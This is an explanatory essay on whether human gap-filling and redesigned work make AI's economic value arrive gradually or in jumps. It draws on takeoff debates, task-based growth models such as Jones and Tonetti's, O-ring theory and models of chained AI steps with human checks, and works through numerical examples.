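# Do human workarounds and redesigned work make the value of AI arrive gradually?

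## The missing-piece argument and the reply that people fill the gaps

Forecasters disagree about whether the economic value of artificial intelligence (AI) will grow gradually or in jumps. The missing-piece argument for jumps is that AI adds little value to a job until it has the last skill the job requires, and then adds a great deal at once. The usual reply is that people supply the missing skills in the meantime, and organizations rearrange the work so that those skills matter less. Value would then accumulate long before AI could do the job alone. This dispute is part of a wider debate about "takeoff", the transition from AI having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence.

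A small publishing job illustrates the argument. A researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, wanted to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and the group's website. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that in a trial, ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, carried over some of the article but got the footnotes badly wrong. The researcher counted a task as complete only if the result was good enough to use. He gave AI a 10 percent chance of doing the whole job, very slowly, by the end of 2026, and a 50 percent chance by mid-2028. Agents have improved a great deal since that trial and may now handle footnotes well, but plenty of jobs contain a similar step.

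Suppose the job takes an editor 60 minutes: 40 for the text, headings and pictures, and 20 for the footnotes. An agent that does the first part perfectly but scrambles the footnotes is worth nothing to a publisher with no editor available, because the article can't be published. The agent could have improved at headings for years without becoming useful to that publisher. When a new version also gets the footnotes right, the publisher immediately saves all 60 minutes.

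*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) expresses the same idea as a formula. A job stays with a person as long as it has at least one core task that AI can't do. If AI can do a share β of all tasks, and a job's τ core tasks are drawn independently from all tasks, the chance that AI can do the entire job is β^τ. For a job with ten core tasks, that chance is about 0.1 percent when AI can do half of all tasks, 35 percent when it can do 90 percent of them, and 90 percent when it can do 99 percent. Most of the gain comes late, but β^τ rises continuously with β. Even if each job were automated overnight, different jobs would be automated on different dates, so the gain across the whole economy could rise steeply without a single jump.

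Tests of AI agents have given the premise some support. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* analyzes *Kwa and colleagues*' measurements on research-engineering tasks and finds that the results fit well with a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. On that model, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and one in sixteen four-hour tasks. The fit suggests that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. It describes agents working without a colleague to catch the first mistake, which is the condition the reply disputes.

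The argument also applies to whole fields, such as science and technology. Holden Karnofsky had forecast explosive progress there once AI could automate everything research requires. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he considers that AI might manage 99 percent of this work and still be unable to run the experiments it proposed or get regulatory clearance for them. The last 1 percent could then hold back the rest. In his words, "Automating 'almost everything' could be very different from automating everything." He adds that fully automating a few activities, such as making computers, solar panels and robots, might be enough for his conclusions to hold.

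### Uneven skills

The best-known statement of both the argument and the reply is the "uneven skills" entry in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do everything a person can do. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published the page in February 2018 and last revised it in May 2020. The page covers eleven arguments for expecting a sudden leap.

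The entry argues that to replace a person at a task, a system must reach some minimum ability on every skill the task involves. Because skills improve at different rates, many of the system's skills will be far better than a person's by the time its worst skill is good enough. For example, a self-driving car that is safe enough to drive in all circumstances might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve sharply when such cars become common. By the same reasoning, the first system to match people over a wide range of tasks would greatly exceed them on some.

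AI Impacts gives two answers. One is that uneven skills should cause a leap whenever one kind of process replaces another, but such replacements are common and large leaps seem to be rare. This answer depends on a historical count that the group calls incomplete. The group also concedes that it may have overlooked leaps of this type because they resemble the ordinary first appearance of a product.

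The other answer disputes the premise that the machine has to replace a person in one go, which "seems usually false". People can generally use a new technology alongside their own skills, though this is less efficient than a fully integrated system. Self-driving cars, for instance, will not suddenly improve navigation, because drivers already let computers find the route.

The entry then gives an exception to its reply. If a computer is fast but cannot drive safely, a person who does the steering cannot gain its speed. A driver can take a finished route from a computer and follow it at a human pace, but quick reactions are useful only at the moment of steering, when whoever steers sets the pace. The same limit applies to other advantages of software, such as working all night or running in a thousand copies, whenever a person has to handle each piece of work. Driverless taxi services with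 remote staff have since tested this exception in practice.

The revised AI Impacts page leaves open whether AI will make a large leap. It reports no "seemingly compelling arguments" that such a leap is more likely for AI than the very low rate for technologies in general, but notes that many thinkers disagree. Katja Grace (2018), announcing the collection in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, similarly wrote that none of the arguments had convinced her so far, but that she was probably missing something, because so many people who had thought about the subject expected a sudden local takeoff.

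### What Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed on

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave the most general form of the reply in a 2021 written conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment who has long expected abrupt change. Yudkowsky had suggested that the history of AI would probably contain odd thresholds, as human history did when culture appeared. Ngo answered that AI's impact should show few thresholds, because humans will at every point do whatever AI cannot. He thought that culture had been a sharp threshold for humans because they had no other intelligent species to learn it from, and that they would have developed more gradually if they had.

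Yudkowsky replied that people filling the gaps, or something like it, was part of why he expected AI to have little effect on GDP until it became powerful enough to bypass the human economy entirely. He thought each earlier system would add one ability that humans lack or have only in a weaker form. Entrepreneurs would then build industries that relied mostly on humans and used AI for that one ability, collect the profits and attempt nothing more ambitious.

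Ngo and Yudkowsky drew opposite conclusions from the same premise. Ngo thought human help makes each improvement in AI useful as it comes, so the gains accumulate. Yudkowsky thought AI's contributions stay small while it depends on that help, and that the abrupt change comes when it no longer does. The premise alone doesn't settle the disagreement, because a person who fills gaps makes a half-skilled machine useful early on but also limits how much it can produce. The answer depends on how much of the work the machine has taken over by the time it can do without the person. Leopold Aschenbrenner later raised a related objection, that AI that needs no workarounds may arrive before firms have finished building them.

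Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the broader case for gradual change in his essay "Takeoff speeds", published in February 2018 within a day of Grace's announcement. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one with almost as large an effect. He also argued that by the time people leave a process altogether, they will have been improving its output only modestly, so their departure will not suddenly remove a bottleneck. Yudkowsky, commenting on the essay in September 2021, called this a poor description of how horses gave way to cars, or of how humans dropped out of playing Go. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

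### Filling gaps, redesigning tasks and investing early

The reply combines two mechanisms, and the footnote job can illustrate both. In gap-filling, people do, check or correct the parts of a job that AI does badly. The editor lets the agent port the text, then spends 10 minutes checking it and 20 minutes on the notes, which saves 30 of the job's 60 minutes. When the agent can later handle footnotes and no longer needs checking, the publisher saves the other 30 minutes, rather than all 60 at once as it would have without gap-filling.

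Task redesign changes the job so that the weak skill matters less. The publisher might drop footnotes and put links in the text instead, so the agent can port the whole article without learning to handle footnotes. Filling the gap takes human time on every article, whereas a redesign takes effort once and can mean that the editor's pace no longer limits the work. But authors and readers have to accept a different kind of article, and the gain may still come all at once, on the day the new house style takes effect.

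Gap-filling can fail even with a willing editor. If the agent's errors are hard to spot and checking takes 40 minutes, the editor saves nothing, and the full 60-minute jump returns. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper, describes another way it can fail. Doing one task often makes a worker better at related tasks, so an editor who never handles the text may become slower with the notes. In the paper's model, automating the first few tasks in a closely related cluster may add little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more, because it then becomes worthwhile to use the automation fully. The value therefore comes late in such a cluster, even though people are present throughout.

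AI Impacts gives a separate argument for gradual change, based on investment rather than workarounds. It is replying to the idea that steady technical progress could still produce a jump in economic value at "payoff thresholds". If a gun were a hundred times more useful with bullets traveling at just over 500 meters per second than at just under, and current guns managed 100, makers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times more to reach 500. If they succeeded, bullet speed might jump, but buyers would pay far more for the far better gun, and the makers would have spent most of the gain on developing it. By the same reasoning, developers who foresee the reward for handling footnotes in the publishing job will work on footnotes early.

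AI Impacts presents this as theory and does not know how well the record supports it. Its one supporting case is nuclear weapons, which jumped in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. The argument also requires that developers can tell which skill is missing and that money can produce it sooner. Evidence for early investment should therefore not count as evidence that people fill gaps, or the reverse. The same goes for the group's answer to the idea of a "human-competition threshold", a jump in value when machines go from slightly worse than people to slightly better. People differ in skill, and the margin between person and machine differs from task to task, so there is no single threshold. These differences spread the jumps out over time, as in the β^τ formula, without changing the size of each one.

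### Smooth, slow and the handover

A smooth rise is one without a jump far above the earlier trend. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. In 2007, for example, the rating of the best chess programs jumped by a little over five years' worth of progress. Jumps of more than about ten years appear to be rare on measures that people naturally care about; the group had verified around five such jumps.

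The method leaves out the first appearance of something new, since a move from zero to any positive number would count as infinitely many years of progress. This matters for the missing-piece argument, in which AI is worth nothing on a job until the day it is worth a lot. A fair test would use a broader measure that was already changing, such as the cost of publishing an article by any means. Even on such a measure, progress may not be smooth just because people fill the gaps. If editing time per article had been falling by 5 percent a year, a sudden drop from 60 minutes to 30 would equal more than thirteen years of progress. Progress is smooth only if the agent's help grows in many small steps.

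A smooth takeoff can still be very fast, but writers have often used "slow" to mean both smooth and long in calendar time. AI Impacts records that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling is growth of about 19 percent a year, several times the usual rate. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that the researcher Tom Davidson dislikes the usual terms partly for this reason. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* forecasts that even a gradual transition could be short. Assuming that AGI comes by 2100, it gives a 50 percent chance that AI will go from being able to do 20 percent of the economy's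 cognitive tasks to all of them in under three years, and a 25 percent chance that this will take less than one year.

Whether a rise looks smooth also depends on what one measures. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI improves steadily but has no major effect on total output until it is close to transforming everything. Suppose AI's contribution starts at 0.1 percent of the size of the rest of the economy and doubles every year. It adds 0.1 percentage points in the first year and 6.4 in the seventh, even though its own growth rate stays constant.

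AI skills can also improve quickly. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) discusses findings by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, that language models can go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding in a few years. How much value such an improvement adds depends on how much people had already gained from using the models when they were only partly skilled.

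The handover is the point at which the person can leave a job without loss, which may not be when the last employee leaves. *Full automation is a slippery metric* points out that if one person watched over every self-driving car in the world, driving would not be fully automated, but removing that person would make little economic difference. A better guide is how much human time each unit of work still takes just before the handover. An editor who spends 30 minutes on each article can publish 16 in an eight-hour day, or 48 at 10 minutes each and 480 at one minute. If the time falls gradually like this, removing the last minute changes little. If it stays at 30 minutes until the agent masters footnotes, as in the exception about speed and steering, output goes from 16 articles a day to as many as the computers can process, even though half the time saving came years earlier.

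### What the evidence would have to show

If people working with AI do better than people alone, that supports the claim that value starts early, but it does not show whether value will rise slowly or whether it will jump at the handover. Direct evidence about a jump can come only from work where the handover has already happened, so chess and driverless services deserve more weight than their share of the economy would suggest.

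| Evidence | The reply gains support if | It loses support if |
|---|---|---|
| Economic models | output rises with each task that AI takes over, on realistic assumptions | output barely moves until AI can do the last task |
| Controlled experiments | a person makes an inadequate AI useful, even after the time spent checking | people miss its errors, or checking uses up the time saved |
| Human-computer chess | the human partner's contribution shrank gradually before it vanished | the partner mattered a great deal until programs suddenly needed no help |
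| Coding assistants | developers finish more usable software with each better model | they produce more code but no more finished software |
| Services with people behind the machine | staff time per ride or order falls steadily | staff time stays high until the service can drop its staff altogether |
| Earlier reorganizations of firms | partial changes paid off along the way | gains came only once the whole firm had changed |
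| Business surveys and revenue | measured benefits grow while people are still doing part of the work | use spreads widely and benefits stay flat |
| AI laboratories' own figures | research speeds up in step with AI's growing share of the work | AI does most of the work and research speeds up only when people step aside |

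## Economic models in which people do what the machine cannot

Economists often describe a job, or a whole economy, as a set of tasks divided between people and machines. In those terms, the missing-piece argument is that the last task a machine learns should add far more output than the tasks before it.

### A job with 100 tasks

Suppose a job has 100 tasks that each take a person one hour, and AI is 100 times faster at any task it has mastered. If AI does 50 tasks and a person does the other 50, the job takes 50.5 hours instead of 100, which is about twice as fast. The job goes about 9 times as fast when AI does 90 tasks, about 50 times as fast when it does 99, and 100 times as fast when it does them all. With no person to do the rest, AI cannot finish the job until it masters the last task, and the speed-up then jumps from nothing to 100 times.

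Now suppose that a person must check everything the AI does, and that each check takes 12 minutes, or 20 percent of the task's normal time. The speed-up is then 4.6 when the AI can do 99 of the 100 tasks and 4.8 when it can do all of them. Mastering the last task makes little difference because the person already spends nearly all the time checking. When the checks stop, the job shrinks from 21 hours to one, and the speed-up rises to 100. The speed-up therefore still jumps when checking ends, even though having people fill the gaps has removed the jump at the last task.

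| Tasks AI can do | Speed-up with no person | Speed-up if a person does the rest | Speed-up if a person also checks AI's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | none | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 90 | none | 9.2 | 3.5 |
| 99 | none | 50 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 4.8, then 100 when checking stops |

The second jump is smaller if checking time falls gradually. As the time per check drops from 12 minutes to 6, then 3, then 36 seconds, the speed-up on the full job rises from 4.8 to 9, then 17, then 50. Reviewing only one result in ten could also raise the speed-up to 33. But if a law or contract requires a signature on every item, each check may take 12 minutes until the rule changes. Cost can also keep people involved for a long time. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that reaching near-perfect accuracy is disproportionately expensive, so keeping people for the remaining work is often the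 cheapest choice.

Even without checks, the result depends on the speed of the machine. In the example, automating the last task doubles the speed of the job, which is not far out of line with the 50% gain from the task before it. If AI were 1,000 times faster than a person, the speed-up would be 91 at 99 tasks and 1,000 at 100, an elevenfold jump. At 10,000 times faster, automating the last task would multiply the speed by about 100. The jumps are this large because the person's one remaining hour, though a small part of the original job, is nearly all of the time the job still takes. As in the exception about speed and steering, the faster the machine is, the smaller the human part has to become before removing it stops mattering.

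### How far one input can replace another

The 100-task job needs every task in a fixed amount. In practice, plenty of one thing can partly make up for a shortage of another, and economists measure how far with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. For two inputs with equal weights, AI work A and human work H, a standard formula for output Y is:

Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

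If AI input (A) and human work (H) both start at 1, output is also 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, ρ is −3. Doubling the AI input gives (½ × ⅛ + ½)^(−1/3), or about 1.21, so output rises by 21 percent. As AI input grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and output approaches (½)^(−1/3), or about 1.26. More AI therefore cannot raise output by more than about 26 percent if the amount of human work stays the same.

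| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from doubling the AI input | Gain from unlimited AI input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 700% |
| 1 | 41% | no limit |

The first doubling is worth roughly the same at any of these elasticities, but the total gain varies enormously, so early results from AI are a poor guide to the value of adding more. At low elasticities, most of the gain comes early and value then stalls, which is the reverse of what the missing-piece argument predicts.

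The speed-up stalls because the formula holds human work fixed. In a 100-task job, the person moves to the remaining tasks. When AI does 50 of the tasks, making it infinitely fast raises the speed-up only from 1.98 to 2, while extending it to 40 more tasks raises the speed-up to 9. Growth then depends mostly on how fast machines take over new tasks.

### Jones and Tonetti's model of automation

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, preliminary draft, March 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure this for a real economy. In its model, output requires a fixed range of tasks with an elasticity of substitution below one, so every task is a potential weak link. Within each task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. People therefore do the tasks that machines can't yet do at a competitive price, which makes the model a formal version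 of gap-filling.

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity at 0.3, based partly on studies of how easily capital replaces labor. Those studies' estimates range from about 0.3 to 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits because they include the effect of moving tasks from people to machines. They also point out that the share of US business income paid to computers fell from around 4.3 percent in the late 1990s to 3.0 percent, although computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen. Neither piece of evidence concerns modern AI directly. Researchers have also tried to measure the elasticity for software work.

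Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in different years. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in US private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Combining these figures with official data on output, labor and capital, they estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

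The paper calls this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement in private business would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The list includes only tasks that people already performed in 1950. The model counts new ways of doing a task as productivity improvements, but it does not include firms that redesign their work so that a task disappears.

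#### Why the switch itself adds nothing

In the paper's model, moving a task from people to machines adds no growth at the moment of the switch, which supports the reply to the missing-piece argument. Suppose a clerk does a task for $100, and the cost of doing it by machine is falling by 5 percent a year. The firm switches when the machine's cost reaches $100, and saves nothing that day. Ten years later the machine does the task for $60, and the firm saves $40 because it moved the task to something that improves quickly.

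That gain is very large over long periods. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 percent of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been lost if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950. Machines would have kept improving, but only at tasks that mattered less and less. With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss would still be 57 percent.

However, the proof assumes that costs and machine productivity change smoothly. If an AI goes straight from failing at the clerk's task to doing it for $1, it skips the break-even point, and the firm saves $99 on the first day. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that such automation brings an initial jump. So the result can't refute the missing-piece argument, which is about these cases.

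When people fill the gaps in what AI can do, there is reason to expect its value to arrive more gradually. The firm's cost of using AI for a task includes the AI's attempt, a person's check and any repairs. The total might be $150 with a poor model, $100 with a better one and $40 with a good one. The firm starts using AI when the total reaches $100, long before the AI can do the task alone.

The same reasoning applies to the last check. A firm that is free to choose will stop checking when the errors it expects to miss cost less than the checks. At that point the time saved and the added errors roughly cancel out. The speed-up in the 100-task job would still jump from 4.8 to 100, but the value net of errors would not. That value would jump if a rule had kept the checks in place long after they stopped being worthwhile, if the firm could not measure the errors, or if a new model was far more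 reliable than the last.

#### Free software and free thought

Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of costs, output grows by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. If machines did all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, the gain would be 18 percent at an elasticity of 0.3 and more than 200 percent at 0.75.

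A separate essay by Jones, published in the summer of 2026, contains a similar calculation. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones's essay counts cognitive labor as half of the economy's inputs and finds that replacing all of it would raise GDP by 19 percent. That implies an elasticity of about 0.2.

These figures are best read as the gain before anyone changes jobs. They would be higher if the displaced programmers and accountants moved to the remaining tasks, but the calculation holds the output of those tasks constant. In the 100-task job, speed doubles when AI can do half the tasks because the workers move to the other half.

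#### Two simulations

To look further ahead, Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up research as well as production. More automation produces more ideas, which lead to better machines and further automation. They run this model under two assumptions about how fast machines improve and consider three long-run outcomes for each: machines eventually do every task, the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it, or people always do 3 percent of tasks.

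In the first simulation, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Annual growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth. The three outcomes look the same for about 75 years, so an observer could not tell from growth statistics in that period whether machines would eventually do everything.

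The second simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people did. Growth begins at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. No real economy could reach infinite income, so the result means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. In newer runs that Jones presented in May 2026, growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent by 2040.

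In both simulations, explosive growth does not begin until the last weak links are gone. If machines became infinitely productive at 95 percent of tasks and could never do the other 5 percent, the model's formula implies that output would rise to about 3.6 times its starting level. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, assumed to be 0.5 percent a year. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) likewise argues that growth speeds up only when the vast majority of weak links are gone, which delays the large gains.

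Output rises at every stage, which supports the reply, but the largest gains come at the end, which supports the missing-piece argument. The simulations are smooth partly by design, since tasks reach their break-even points one after another. They show that decades of visible acceleration can come before a steep rise at the end, provided that tasks are automated in sequence.

### Objections to the model

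Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the model contains little that is specific to AI. He was responding to an earlier version in which growth took longer to accelerate. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), which summarizes a talk the authors gave that February, reports a 75-year delay before explosive growth. The computer-industry simulation in the March draft shortens that delay considerably, but most of Coey's objections are to the model's structure, which has not changed.

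He points out that new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks at once, whereas real companies have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks. This is a version of AI Impacts' argument about early investment. But care work and construction have been expensive for decades, so inventors have long had strong reasons to automate them, and the historical rates already include some of this effort. The objection is stronger if AI makes such effort much more productive than before.

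Coey also doubts that research will go on working as it has. The model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and it uses past experience to set how much harder new ideas become to find. These assumptions matter a lot for the slow simulation. Jones and Tonetti summarize the feedback from ideas to output and back in one number, Φ. If Φ is above one, growth explodes; if it is below one, growth settles at a steady rate. For private business Φ is 0.95, so a research process 6 percent more responsive to spending would raise it above one. If each new idea made later ones harder to find by less than the model assumes, with the relevant parameter at −1 instead of −2, Φ would be about 1.4.

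Even after crossing that line, growth takes decades to explode in the computer-industry simulation, where Φ is about 2. Coey's objection therefore casts serious doubt on the model's forecast of eventual growth, but less on its forecast that getting there will take a long time, unless AI also changes how fast machines take over tasks.

He suggests adding "digital workers", AI labor that companies can build up by investing in it. This would have that effect if these workers could do everything. If they could do only cognitive work, the physical tasks would remain weak links, and the calculation about cognitive tasks would apply again.

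The objection most relevant to gap-filling is that the model gives each task to either a person or a machine. Coey notes that people often use AI to do a task jointly. Suppose that in the 100-task job AI also doubles the person's speed on tasks it can't do alone. The job would then go 17 times as fast, instead of 9, when AI can do 90 tasks alone, and 67 times as fast, instead of 50, when it can do 99. Automating the last task would raise the speed by half instead of doubling it. Because joint work brings gains earlier and makes the last one smaller, the model probably understates how much human work makes AI's value arrive gradually.

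The blogger at Bayesian Investor made a different criticism in July 2026, after hearing Jones speak. He expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest case. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep doing for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through the night. The blogger predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth depends on, mainly because robots will be able to do general physical work. He argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links no longer depend on human labor.

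Jones and Tonetti agree that growth can explode once the human weak links are gone, so they and the blogger disagree mostly about when that will happen. By their count, people still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. Getting that down to 1 percent by 2030 would require automating the remaining tasks at about 42 percent a year on their measure, ten times the historical rate in the computer industry. The blogger thinks the historical rate doesn't predict the future one, because AI systems now transfer what they learn from one task to another. His main evidence is METR's finding that AI can complete increasingly long tasks. But METR measures mostly software work, and extending the trend to wiring and nursing is the part of his forecast that most needs support.

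The elasticity would still matter if something other than labor were the weak link. The blogger himself expects energy to limit growth, and Conversable Economist adds land, natural resources, and organizational and political change. A shortage of any of these would hold back output just as a shortage of workers does. The shortage could ease at a different speed, however, since robots could build power stations much faster than a country can raise more workers.

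If the blogger is right about robots, that matters more for how smoothly AI's value arrives than for growth. In a 100-task job with 19 tasks left to a person, the speed-up is about 5. A single technology that mastered all 19 at about the same time would raise it to 100. There would be a jump even though people had been filling the gaps throughout, and only the years needed to build enough robots would soften it.

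### Task quality and adoption in bundles

Jones and Tonetti's model is about how much of each task gets done, while a related group of models is about how well each task is done. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) describes production in which a mistake in any of several tasks can spoil the result, so small differences in quality multiply. The economist Michael Kremer named the theory after the rubber seals whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart after launch in 1986. If a product needs ten tasks and each goes right 95 percent of the time, the whole product comes out right only about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent per task, the figure is about 90 percent.

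*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models workers who share their jobs with machines. The value of the output is the quality of each task multiplied together. The worker has a fixed number of hours, and the quality of each task depends on the time spent on it. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and can take more care over strategy.

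In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas models a worker who divides h hours equally among n tasks, spending h/n hours on each. After machines take over k of the tasks, the worker has h/(n − k) hours for each of the rest, and the quality of those tasks rises in proportion. Suppose there are ten tasks, each with a starting quality of 1, and output is the product of their qualities. A machine that does one task only half as well as the worker did still raises output by 29 percent, because the other nine tasks each improve by a ninth, and (10/9)^9 × 0.5 is about 1.29.

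This is a strong version of gap-filling, in which the person does what the machine leaves undone and also compensates for its weakness. It probably overstates the effect, since spending twice as long on a contract rarely makes it twice as good. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* cites a study of firms that offers some indirect evidence for the mechanism. In those firms, greater average exposure to AI reduced demand for labor, but exposure concentrated in a few tasks could increase it, as workers moved to the remaining work.

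The same mechanism explains why firms may adopt AI in bundles. Each task that a machine takes over makes the worker better at the rest, which raises the value of automating the next one. Suppose renting a machine for one task costs as much as the worker's entire original output was worth, and machine quality rises slowly from zero. One machine alone would pay for itself only once its quality reached 0.77 of the worker's original standard, but three together pay for themselves at 0.69. The firm therefore rents no machines until quality reaches 0.69, then automates three tasks at once, even though the technology has improved smoothly.

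When the firm in this example switches, its output jumps from 1 to 4, but the three machines cost 3, so it is left with 1, the same as before. Its profit then climbs quickly, to nearly 2.8 when machine quality reaches 0.75. As with Jones and Tonetti's break-even point, a firm that switches as soon as it is worthwhile gains nothing at that moment. Bundled adoption can make use and output jump without a jump in net value, so sudden adoption is weak evidence for the missing-piece argument. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) derives similar jumps from AI doing neighboring steps in a row, without relying on a worker shifting time between tasks.

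A job's last task is different because automating it also saves the worker's wage. Imas argues that a company has much more reason to spend $10 million automating a task if it is the only one left than if 19 others would remain. He expects jobs built around a few core tasks, such as long-haul trucking, to be at greater risk than a management consultant's. A reader replying to him concluded that firms might not invest in automating white-collar jobs with many connected tasks until only the last task was left. The worker would become more and more valuable up to that point, then be replaced overnight.

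That would be abrupt for the worker, but not necessarily for output. In the ten-task example, a worker with one task left spends all ten hours on it and does it ten times as well as before. A machine that only matched the original standard would cut output by nine tenths. To replace the worker without reducing output, it would have to do the task as well as someone who spends all day on it, so the worker's concentration on that task delays the replacement. But the example considers only the quality of one worker's output, and leaves out how much more the firm could produce once no work had to wait for a person.

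## Economic models in which firms redesign the work

In the 100-task job, a person checked every task the AI did, which kept the speed-up below fivefold until the checking stopped. A firm might instead let the AI do several tasks in a row and check only the final result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* models when this is worthwhile and how the organization of work changes as AI improves. Firms in the model reorganize abruptly, which raises the question of whether the value of AI then arrives abruptly too.

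### Steps, checks and chains

In the model, making a product takes a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, AI can do it and a person can check the result, or AI can do it as part of a chain. In a chain, AI does consecutive steps and a person checks only the result of the last one. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. She might define the question herself, let AI do everything from fetching the data to drafting the report, check the draft and then present it.

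If the result is wrong, AI runs the whole chain again and the person checks again, until the result is right. The expected human time is therefore the time for one check divided by the chance that every step in the chain succeeds. Suppose a check takes 30 minutes and AI succeeds at each of three steps 80 percent of the time. The chain succeeds 51 percent of the time, so the person spends about 59 minutes checking it on average. Checking the three steps separately would take almost two hours.

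The paper's model favors chains by assuming that the check takes the same time however long the chain is and catches every failure. In practice, someone who reads a draft report may not notice that AI fetched the wrong data two steps earlier. According to the paper, chaining can still be worthwhile if each extra step adds a little checking time, but the paper doesn't show that it is worthwhile when the check misses errors.

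### Why AI may do a step that people do better

The paper's main example has three steps. With its time units read as minutes, the figures are:

| Step | By hand | One check | AI's success rate | AI with its own check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the steps are assigned one at a time, the person should do the first two and AI the last, which takes 35.4 minutes in total. Having AI do all three as a single chain takes only 15.6 minutes. AI gets the whole chain right about once in four attempts, but the person only has to do one 4-minute check per attempt.

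Most of the saving comes from the first step, which AI almost always gets right but which would take a person 25 minutes to do or check. Inside a chain, nobody has to check it. If the person did the second step by hand, the chain would break there, and someone would have to do or check the first step separately. So AI also does the second step, even though it fails 70 percent of the time. In this case AI can make up for its failures by trying again, which takes little of the person's time as long as they can spot a failure quickly.

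The order of the steps also matters. In another of the paper's examples, AI can do two steps of a job fairly well and two badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the plan that needs the least human time uses no AI and takes 28 units. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI does both as a chain and the total falls to about 24. Firms that can reorder their work may therefore get some value from an AI that was useless to them before.

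### A job with five steps

Suppose a job has five steps that each take a person an hour, each check takes half an hour, and AI is equally good at every step. The table shows the hours of human time for three ways of dividing the job into chains, with the lowest figure in bold. The three-chain division has two chains of two steps and a single checked step, and the two-chain division has one chain of three steps and one of two.

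| AI's success rate at each step | Three chains | Two chains | One chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | **3.6** | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| 70% | 2.8 | **2.5** | 3.0 |
| 80% | 2.2 | 1.8 | **1.5** |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.3 | **0.85** |

Below a success rate of 50 percent, the firm does everything by hand in five hours. At 50 percent it switches from no AI to three chains. It switches to two chains at about 62 percent and to one at about 75 percent, and the staff's work changes abruptly at each switch.

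The lowest cost does not jump, however. Under any one arrangement, human time falls continuously as AI improves, and the firm always chooses the cheapest arrangement, so it switches when two arrangements cost the same. When it goes from two chains to one, both arrangements need about 2.04 hours of human time, so the switch itself saves nothing. The same is true of a single task at Jones and Tonetti's break-even point.

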